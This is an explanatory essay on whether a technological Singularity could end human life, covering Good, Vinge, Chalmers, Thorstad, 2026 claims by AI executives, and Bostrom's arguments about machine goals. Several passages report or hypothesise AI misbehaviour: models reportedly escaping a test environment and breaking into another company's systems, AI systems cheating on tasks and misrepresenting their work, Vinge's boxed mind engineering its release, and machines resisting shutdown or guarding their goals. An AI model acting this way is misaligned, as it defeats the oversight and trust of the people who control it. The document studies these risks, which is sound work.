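# Whether the Singularity could end human life, and whether humans can merge with machines

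## What the Singularity is and what it would mean for human life to end

The technological Singularity is the supposed point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and drives change faster than people can follow. The idea usually involves a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field of thought. It also usually involves an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Some people who expect the Singularity fear that it will kill everyone or leave humans with no say over their future. Some, including people who share this fear, hope that humans can survive it by merging with machines, which may mean anything from getting a brain implant to running a person's mind on a computer.

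### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British mathematician Irving John Good described the feedback loop in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than itself, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits him with the whole concept on the strength of this passage. Good was mostly optimistic about the idea. He opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, but he worried about control and added the condition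 that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, gave the idea its lasting name. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the idea in print. He gave a fuller statement ten years later at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in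 the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered an intellect greater than ours essential to the Singularity. Without one, he wrote, people would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them.

Vinge used an analogy to explain why he expected the Singularity to be a break from the past rather than more of the same. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, because selection has to try out each variation in the world. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials far faster still would be to us roughly what we are to animals, and our existing models of the future would stop working. In a remark that Elon University reproduces, Vinge explained the name by saying that things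 beyond that point are "completely unknowable".

Vinge called a human-like mind running very fast "weakly" superhuman. What he called a "strongly" superhuman mind would be stranger, because its thinking would differ from ours in more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would ever reach a human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. Presumably it wouldn't, and people who try to picture a strongly superhuman mind are in a similar position to the dog.

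The inventor Ray Kurzweil took up the term in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and returned to it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He was much more willing to predict what lay ahead. He argued that computing and several other technologies improve exponentially. By extending these trends, he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, when a thousand dollars would buy a billion times the computing power of all the human brains alive when he wrote. He kept both dates in the later book. He also expected humans to escape the limits of their biological bodies and brains. Kahn (2026) explains in *Welcome to the singularity* that they would do this by joining with computers through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces, devices that link the brain to a computer by reading signals from it or sending signals to it.

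Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, complained in 2007 that definitions of the Singularity conflict, and some do. For example, predicting what a thousand dollars will buy in 2045 is inconsistent with defining the Singularity as an era that nobody can foresee.

Merging with machines was already part of Vinge's idea of the Singularity, so Kahn oversimplifies a little in treating it as Kurzweil's addition. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He spent a good part of his essay on interfaces, from human-computer chess teams to brain implants. But Vinge saw merging as one way the Singularity might arrive. He had hoped it would prove clearly safer, but he ended up unsure.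 Kurzweil sees merging as what humans get out of the Singularity and much of the reason to look forward to it.

### The claims that it has begun

In 2026 several technology executives announced that the Singularity had started. They meant different things by the word, and their claims would require quite different evidence to confirm.

Stripe, a payments company, made the most modest claim, despite its wording. Its founders, Patrick and John Collison, wrote to investors in August that the world had entered the singularity as of January 1st. Primack and Lawler (2026), in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*, reported that the company uses the word for a major inflection point in long-term trends. *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*, in The Free Press Journal, reported that the founders conceded the term is vague and possibly overused, and pointed to a sharp rise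 in the rate at which people start new firms. Kahn relays Stripe's own figures, which show that incorporations through its Atlas service more than doubled and new sign-ups rose by half year on year. A boom in one-person companies that run on AI tools would satisfy this sense of the word, even without a superhuman machine.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said "The singularity is here" in October, in a lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), he argued that AI is starting to accelerate scientific discovery, and that this could close a loop in which discoveries improve technology and better technology allows better AI. The singularity in this sense requires a measurable rise in the pace of science. Clark quoted Vinge in support,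 but this definition leaves out the machine smarter than any human that Vinge considered essential. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which draws on Reuters, covers the same lecture but describes the "singularity" as AI development outpacing human control, which might not happen even if science sped up a great deal.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July that "we're now, like, in the singularity", and that he expected it to be hugely positive. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interprets his remark to mean that AI can now improve itself. For that to be true, AI systems would have to be doing a substantial share of the work of building their successors. Altman expects a gradual transition, though, and Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026)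 cautions against taking his remark as confirmation that OpenAI has a system that can improve itself indefinitely. Several researchers say that current models still depend on objectives, computing infrastructure and training methods that humans supply.

Altman's statement could be read more strongly because, days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In *Sam Altman, șeful OpenAI, spune că omenirea a intrat în „singularitatea”*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reports an expert's objection in *Fortune* that the models were pursuing one specific objective, and so fell short of a superintelligence that sets its own goals. Critics also pointed out that Altman has a financial interest in OpenAI's success.

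Elon Musk, the last of the four, wrote in January that "we have entered the singularity". Kahn quotes the sentence without giving any grounds for it, so it is hard to tell which sense Musk meant. If he meant the ordinary one, in which machine intelligence exceeds ours, his claim is the largest of the four, and a single sentence does little to support it. Other executives were more reserved. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed humanity only "in the foothills of the singularity", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*, dismissed such talk as speculation and invention.

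### Four things "the end" can mean

Vinge wrote that the human era would end. In a remark that Elon University reproduces, he said the closest analogy he could find was the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom. Many animals lost their independence because of that rise, but only some went extinct. Vinge listed physical extinction as a possible outcome for humans, but it was not his main prediction, and he doubted that it was the most frightening possibility. Since then, people who warn about the end of human life have meant at least four different things.

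The plainest meaning of human life ending is that everyone dies. Clark told an audience at Oxford in May 2026 that in some plausible scenarios the technology still has a greater than zero chance of killing everybody on the planet, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul unui expert*, a Romanian summary of a report in *The Guardian*. Other warnings sound similar but do not necessarily describe extinction. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, told a lecture audience in November that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). Those deaths could occur in a disaster that humanity survives.

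People might also survive but permanently lose control of humanity's future, which writers on AI call disempowerment. Eli Lifland, a co-founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote in a post that The Business Times also quotes that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to twelve months. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) wrote that the more fundamental fear about AI is that it may end the era of human control on Earth. Losing control need not feel bad. Vinge imagined unaltered humans being treated kindly, perhaps while appearing to be the masters of godlike slaves.

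A third possibility is that successors replace us. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called such machines our "mind children", and Minsky thought people should be as content to leave the world to them as to their biological children. Vinge also pictured a much less dignified outcome, in which the closest things left to human beings are minds of roughly human ability that do signal processing inside a larger intelligence. Machines might also kill us all and carry on as our successors. The philosopher Émile Torres therefore distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears permanently, with or without successors, from final extinction, in which our species disappears and leaves no successors.

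Finally, people might change so much that no humans are left, even though nobody dies and no outsider takes over. This could follow from the outcome Vinge thought was the best we could ask for, in which humans become their own successors. If they also became immortal, he argued, their minds would have to grow, because a mind that stays at the same capacity for thousands of years would come to resemble a repeating tape loop. He asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown enough could have with the one it started as. Kurzweil would dispute that such people were no longer human, since he counts going beyond limits as part of being human.

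### Three questions about merging

Musk and Altman have both talked about an eventual need for humans to merge with computers, and Kahn reports that they see merging as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. Whether merging would save anyone involves three separate questions: whether the person who merges survives, whether she remains human, and whether humanity survives.

A person might survive without remaining human. In Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, Gregor Samsa wakes up as a giant insect who still has Gregor's memories and worries about missing his train. Readers easily accept that the insect is Gregor, though his body, at least, is no longer human. Transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to overcome their biological limits, are interested in similar cases in which a person becomes a machine instead of an insect.

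The reverse can happen too. Suppose a device scans a woman, destroys her body and builds an exact flesh-and-blood duplicate in the next room. The woman who walks out is human by any test. It is much less clear that she is the same woman, because the device could have left the original unharmed. There would then have been two women, and nobody would have said that the duplicate was the one who walked in. Being exactly alike is different from being one and the same thing, which philosophers call numerical identity. Some philosophers would still accept the duplicate as the original, but they would need an argument beyond the fact that she is human.

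The fate of humanity is also separate from the fate of individual people. Everyone who was alive in 1850 has died, but humanity has continued. If every living person survived merging with a machine but ceased to be human in the process, there would be no human beings left.

### The argument for extinction

The argument that machines will kill everyone has three premises:

1. Machines will far surpass us in intelligence.
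2. Their aims will conflict with our survival.
3. They will be able to act on those aims.

Good's feedback loop is the usual support for the first premise. The claims of Clark and Altman matter here because such a loop would consist of AI speeding up AI research. But the argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion, because machines that overtook us slowly, over a century, would also satisfy the premise.

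Vinge offers less support for the second premise than one might expect. He says that the kind of machine Good described would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This is a reason to doubt that the machine would obey us. But rabbits are plentiful even though humans have never served them, so the claim that the machine would endanger our lives still needs a separate argument.

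He gives more support for the third. He asks you to imagine that you are confined to your house with only limited data access to the outside, and that your masters think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, he argues, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. But escaping from the house would be much easier than killing everyone outside it.

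The conclusion needs all three premises, so doubts about them compound. For illustration, someone who gives the first a probability of 80 per cent, the second 80 per cent if the first is true, and the third 80 per cent if both of the others are true should give the three together only about 51 per cent. The premises also determine which "end" the argument reaches. If the machines' aims conflict with our control but not with our survival, the same reasoning leads to disempowerment. Rebutting the argument would not rule out other dangers from AI. Clark also warned in Bangkok, as Asianet Newsable reports, that people could use AI to develop biological weapons, a danger that does not depend on the machines having aims of their own.

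## Whether machine intelligence would improve itself past ours

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once someone built an ultraintelligent machine, and he briefly explained why. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out each step of the argument, so anyone who rejects the conclusion can see which step they have to deny. Most of the disagreement is about a single assumption.

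### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers separates three levels of machine. What he calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

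It follows that there will be AI++, or superintelligence. Chalmers allows centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after", so his argument requires slower progress than most people who expect the Singularity predict. He adds "absent defeaters" to every step. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, a ban on research or a lack of interest. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines may not want to take the next step or may stop others from taking it.

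Chalmers has two arguments for step 1, that people will build human-level AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. Second, evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. Neither argument establishes when this will happen. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than half.

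Step 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods can produce a human-level mind but not a smarter one, even when people improve the method. Chalmers gives the example of biological reproduction, since getting better at it would not make our children geniuses. Similarly, a more accurate simulation of a brain is no smarter than the brain itself. But people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm soon after they get it working, and today's AI systems come from machine learning.

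Step 3 is Good's feedback loop. Suppose people build a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. If it is also 10 per cent better at designing intelligent machines, it can build a successor that exceeds it by another 10 per cent, and the gains compound. The loop depends on the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and says it is the most promising place for an opponent to attack.

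The thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence. If that means a hundred times human intelligence on some sensible measure, and each generation gains 10 per cent, 49 generations are enough. If intelligence isn't a single thing, programming ability could play the same role, as long as better programmers can make better programmers still. Chalmers then also has to assume that the abilities we care about rise along with programming ability. This assumption matters for the argument about extinction, because that argument describes an all-round superior intellect, and a machine that improved at little besides writing code would not be one.

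### Two calculations

Chalmers takes one numerical case from an essay that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that machines design computers, that each new generation takes two years' worth of machine thinking, and that each runs twice as fast as the one before. The first generation takes two years of ordinary time. Its successors think twice as fast, so they need one year, then six months, then three:

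2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The total time never passes four years, however many generations there are, so infinitely many fit. The tenth is finished about a day and a half before the four years are up. If each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level within the same four years. Chalmers doesn't think this would literally happen, because the laws of physics set limits. But he sees no reason to think human brains are anywhere near those limits.

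The case assumes that designing a machine requires only thought. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that training an advanced AI system can currently take three months or more. If nobody can shorten that, the gap between generations would shrink towards three months and stay there. If each generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would eventually grow by about 46 per cent a year, and a hundredfold increase would take about sixteen years. This is very fast, but intelligence wouldn't explode to infinity, and people would have some time to react.

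The other case changes the size of the gains. Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, the next improves on it by 5 per cent, the next by 2.5 per cent, and so on:

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

Intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began, and the first three generations take it to 18 per cent above. Extra speed doesn't raise this limit, even if infinitely many generations arrive within four years. Chalmers replies that a mind only slightly more intelligent than ours but vastly faster would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. He is right about that, but Vinge's example of a dog thinking at high speed for a thousand years suggests that speed might not make up for limited intelligence.

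Diminishing gains don't always produce a ceiling. If the gains shrank more slowly, to 10 per cent divided by the generation number, intelligence would rise without limit, but it would take about 620 generations to double. So we need to know how quickly improvements get harder compared with how much the machines' growing ability helps.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this comparison into a condition that people could in principle measure. They start with algorithmic efficiency. When it doubles, developers need half as much computing to train a system of a given ability. Better algorithms affect the pace of further improvement directly, because earlier ideas may help or hinder the search for new ones. They also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems contribute more to research. The condition for a self-sustaining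 acceleration is

a + b × c > 1

where *a* is the percentage by which algorithms that are 1 per cent better directly raise the pace of improvement, *b* is the percentage by which 1 per cent more capability raises it, and *c* is the percentage by which algorithms that are 1 per cent better raise capability. If the total is above 1, the pace rises by a larger proportion than the algorithms have improved, so growth speeds up even when the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stay the same.

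If, for example, *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, the total is 0.8, and progress continues but more slowly than exponential growth. If AI systems then became much more useful to researchers and *b* alone rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. These quantities can also fall again as something else runs short, so an acceleration may not last.

### Whether the gains would keep coming

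In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that growth would stay fast for long enough to take them orders of magnitude further. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught within minutes, and each later one takes longer. Machines doing research would face the same diminishing returns that people do. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs that US regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry spent enormously more on research as its productivity fell eighteenfold.

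Thorstad also warns against assuming that growth will stay fast just because it has been fast so far. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which world population would reach infinity by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations now projects that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Chalmers has little direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. His main example is Alan Turing. He says Turing was only a little more talented at design than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed what he did, so the example is evidence about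 talent for design rather than intelligence. Both objections seem right, so although the thesis may be true, Turing's example doesn't show that it is.

Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. He notes that computing power has grown exponentially while performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction has improved only linearly. On the rating scale used for chess, however, every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in those odds. Chalmers had already conceded that his own argument succeeds on some measures of intelligence and fails on others, and Thorstad's objection has the same problem.

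How much Thorstad's case matters also depends on how fast intelligence has to grow. He says that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he counts as too slow for what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion. But twenty years would be soon enough for the argument about extinction. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author similarly argue that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is nearly as worrying for safety as a strong one, and much easier to defend.

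There is also some evidence about AI research itself, not just drugs or chips. The key quantity is *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If AI systems did all the research, doubling the efficiency of their algorithms would let a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same computers. With *r* above 1, this growing workforce would speed up progress even as the research got harder. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* from historical data of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

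This is the best reply to the fishing-pond argument, because *r* already accounts for ideas in AI getting harder to find. But it rests on limited data and stylised assumptions, and an automated workforce may not behave like a human one. In the online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a critic objected that copies of a single AI system would share all its blind spots. Davidson's co-author asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented engineer at a top laboratory, and argued that her copies could learn different things, whereas a company that kept hiring would have to settle for ever weaker engineers. The critic accepted this for a couple of Avas but thought a company staffed entirely by them would be a "groupthink factory". Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that adding agents and computing power will bring more loss and repetition, keeping progress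 closer to linear than exponential.

The objection that bottlenecks would slow self-improvement is harder to answer. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm take no time and the last tenth takes as long as before, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect something like this in AI research, where systems are likely to help with some parts of the work much more than others. Progress could then speed up briefly, until the parts that AI helps least hold it back. Experiments could be the main bottleneck. Nobody knows yet whether they need proportionally more computing as the largest training runs grow. If they do, Chan and colleagues say that, on the limited data available, software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion.

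Bottlenecks matter less if they are automated quickly enough. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years, partly because higher output paid for more research. However, the simulation assumes that AI fully automates software research, and much of the dispute is about whether it will.

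### Whether machines can supply new ideas

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) thinks that building a system that keeps improving on nothing more than computing, power and data would be a radically different achievement from what exists now. He accepts that AI systems already improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, some of which make it better at finding further changes. AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But in each case people chose the objective and decided how to score the results.

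He compares the problem to making a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have made progress with many of the components over seventy years, but reactions that work in isolation can fail when other compounds are present, and nobody has got all the processes to sustain one another. By analogy, a collection of parts that each improve themselves may be far from a system that improves itself as a whole.

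Klainerman also doubts that AI can be trained to discover new concepts. Researchers train a model by reducing a loss function, a number that measures how far its output is from what they want. He asks what the loss function would be for discovering calculus, evolution or quantum mechanics. No one could have measured progress towards these ideas beforehand, because the ideas changed what counted as progress. An AI system might therefore get very good at working within a framework and still never find the next one. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, humans will keep making the major improvements in AI that require new ideas.

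An intelligence explosion does not require machines to be fully autonomous. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress can accelerate while the number of human researchers stays constant, so people could keep choosing the objectives and contributing the occasional deep idea. The acceleration fails only if those ideas are scarce and the machines can't do without them. In that case, Klainerman has identified a bottleneck, possibly the most important one.

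Chalmers's argument from evolution is one reply to the question about loss functions. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, yet it produced minds that invented calculus. Selecting for one thing can therefore produce a general ability to do another, although this doesn't prove that present training methods will. Klainerman would probably resist the comparison, because he doubts that the mind's creative powers reduce to algorithms and calculations. He and Chalmers disagree about the nature of minds as well as the prospects of AI research. Someone who thinks the brain is a machine has much less reason to believe that new concepts must come from people.

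### What AI was doing for AI research in 2026

No AI architecture has yet shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement, as El Louadi (2025) pointed out in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, but AI systems now do a good deal of the work of building AI systems. El Louadi also noted that annual spending on AI research had risen from 52 billion dollars to a projected 250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. The falling gains are a weak argument for scepticism, because gains on a test with a maximum score have to shrink as scores approach the maximum.

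According to figures collected by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development that Claude, the company's AI model, "leads", or completes with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. In 2023 the best systems could finish research tasks that take experts seconds, and they can now finish tasks that take experts hours or days. They also cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work and sometimes need people to step in.

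Anthropic produced the 26 per cent figure itself, using its own models to make the ratings. The figure also measures who does the work rather than how fast the field moves. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are consistent, because if Claude did 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, the work would get done only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, if some of the work it leads is work that nobody would otherwise have done.

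Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how far AI self-improvement is from an explosion. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On their calibration, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since the arrival of coding agents, programs that write and run code on their own, each point has added about 9 per cent. The feedback is therefore too weak at present to sustain acceleration, but it appears to be getting stronger. In a note for the research organisation METR (2026), Cunningham and a co-author call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

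On the historical estimates, *r* is already above 1, but the feedback still falls short because *r* describes what would happen after AI systems had taken over all the research. People still do much of it, so a more capable model adds less to the total research effort than it would in a fully automated laboratory. If both estimates are roughly right, the main thing holding back an acceleration is the work that AI systems cannot yet do.

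Chan and colleagues reach a similar view. Their paper has attracted attention because its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They say that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They mention tentative extrapolations in which AI systems would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, and think that even full automation within the next few years deserves serious consideration. Pachocki and Clark work for companies trying to automate this research, so they know more about it than outsiders do, but they also have an interest in automation seeming close.

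Some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion sooner. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Cunningham and colleagues' calibration implies that the research loop could sustain its own acceleration by then only if the gain in research productivity from each point of capability rose from about 9 per cent to at least 15 per cent in little more than a year.

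## Whether a superintelligence would have aims at odds with human survival

The second premise of the argument for extinction is that the machines' aims will conflict with our survival. The usual case for this is that great intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, and that almost any aim gives a machine reasons to do things that could harm us.

### Goals and the means to them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave both claims their standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An agent could use that skill to cure a disease or to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough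 memory for complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. It could be true even if every superintelligence people ever built were kind, but it rules out assuming that a machine will be kind because it is intelligent. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, on which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. To conclude that superintelligence is dangerous, one also has to think that bad goals are likely. Bostrom gives some support for this when he says it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that values only calculating the digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

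The other claim goes back to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and guard their goals against modification, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some things help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gets more computers. It therefore has reasons to pursue all three, though it doesn't value them for their own sake.

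This reasoning doesn't require the machine to fear death or be greedy. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and nobody would say people have a drive to file their tax returns, though most have good reason to. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk that it causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) and found that anthropomorphic and speculative ideas of AI prevail. In one paper, AI develops motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. The criticism is fair for such papers, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom's argument, which begins by warning against attributing human motives to machines.

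A modest goal would not necessarily make a machine safe. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the machine has nothing better to do and checking has no downside, it has a reason to continue. A designer could reduce this risk by giving the machine a small penalty for effort or telling it to stop at 99 per cent confidence.

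People might switch a superintelligence off, and they occupy land and use energy that it could use for its own goals. Bostrom accepts that in some situations, helping people would be the best way for a machine to pursue a goal such as calculating more digits of pi. But if the machine came to expect more digits from a world without humans, it would turn against them, even though its goal had not changed.

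### Drawing goals at random

Simple arithmetic makes instrumental convergence look very strong. Suppose a machine can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. We know nothing about its preferences, so we treat all ten outcomes as equally likely to be its favourite. There is then a 90 per cent chance that the machine would prefer to stay on. If staying on left 99 outcomes open, the chance would be 99 per cent.

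In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine this reasoning and finds some of it correct. In one case, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If the agent's preferences are random, it will very probably wait on the first day, because only one of its possible plans involves taking the first prize. Gallow therefore accepts that random preferences produce a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later, but he doubts that this bias is anywhere near enough to lead to human extinction.

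One reason is that the 90 per cent figure depends on how much control the machine has. If staying on leads to one of the nine other outcomes at random, the machine has to compare how much it likes the shutdown outcome with how much it likes those nine on average. That leaves it with two options, shutting down or staying on. Gallow proves that random preferences are equally likely to favour either of two options, so the figure falls from 90 per cent to 50. The figure for a real machine would probably be somewhere in between. For a superintelligence it might be close to 90 per cent, since a superintelligence would be good at controlling what happens next.

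In the shutdown example, the choice that keeps the agent alive also keeps its options open, but the two goals can conflict. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random preferences will probably risk its life at the start.

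Gallow finds a bias towards only one item on Bostrom's list, an agent keeping its own goals, and no comparable bias towards gaining resources, developing technology or improving its own mind. Suppose that an agent will later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, and that changing its goals now would make it choose *a*. It could end up with new goals and *a*, old goals and *a*, or old goals and *b*. Two of these three outcomes require keeping its goals, so if each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it will keep its goals two times out of three.

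He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". An agent with random preferences is slightly more likely to choose acts with predictable results. In one of his illustrations, the agent chooses the most predictable of three acts 38 per cent of the time and the least predictable 29 per cent of the time. Even if a machine were that much more likely to kill everyone than to take some other course of action, it might still be very unlikely to do so if it had thousands of options.

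Gallow also objects, without relying on probabilities, that something can be useful to have but not worth the trouble of getting. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but most people sensibly don't try to become billionaires. A machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and accumulate resources, because that would delay the milk. Some people reply that a superintelligence would have to give up very little to gain power. Gallow answers that nobody can know this without knowing what the machine wants, and so what it would mind giving up. I think this answer is too quick, since power is hard for people to gain largely because their time and ability are limited, and a superintelligence would have more of both. Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that Bostrom's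 argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Buying a lottery ticket, for example, raises your chance of getting rich but is hardly a sensible step towards wealth.

All these results assume that a machine's preferences are drawn at random from all possible sets of preferences. Gallow grants this for the sake of argument, though he considers it a fair worry that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want. If he is right, the bias is weak even on an assumption that suits Bostrom.

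Dropping the assumption that a superintelligence's goals are drawn at random could strengthen or weaken the case that it would threaten human survival. A random draw includes a vast number of goals that no company would try to produce, such as pressing one button and doing nothing else. Companies want systems that complete long projects, make money and solve hard problems, and resources help with nearly all of these, which could strengthen the case. Companies also want systems that follow instructions and accept correction, which could weaken it. The argument therefore depends more on which goals training produces than on the range of possible goals.

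### Whether training installs the aims it rewards

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training won't reliably give an AI system the goals its designers intend. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals directly, and nobody can yet tell from the numbers what goals have resulted. Many different goals would lead to the same good behaviour during training, and engineers can't make sure they get the one they wanted.

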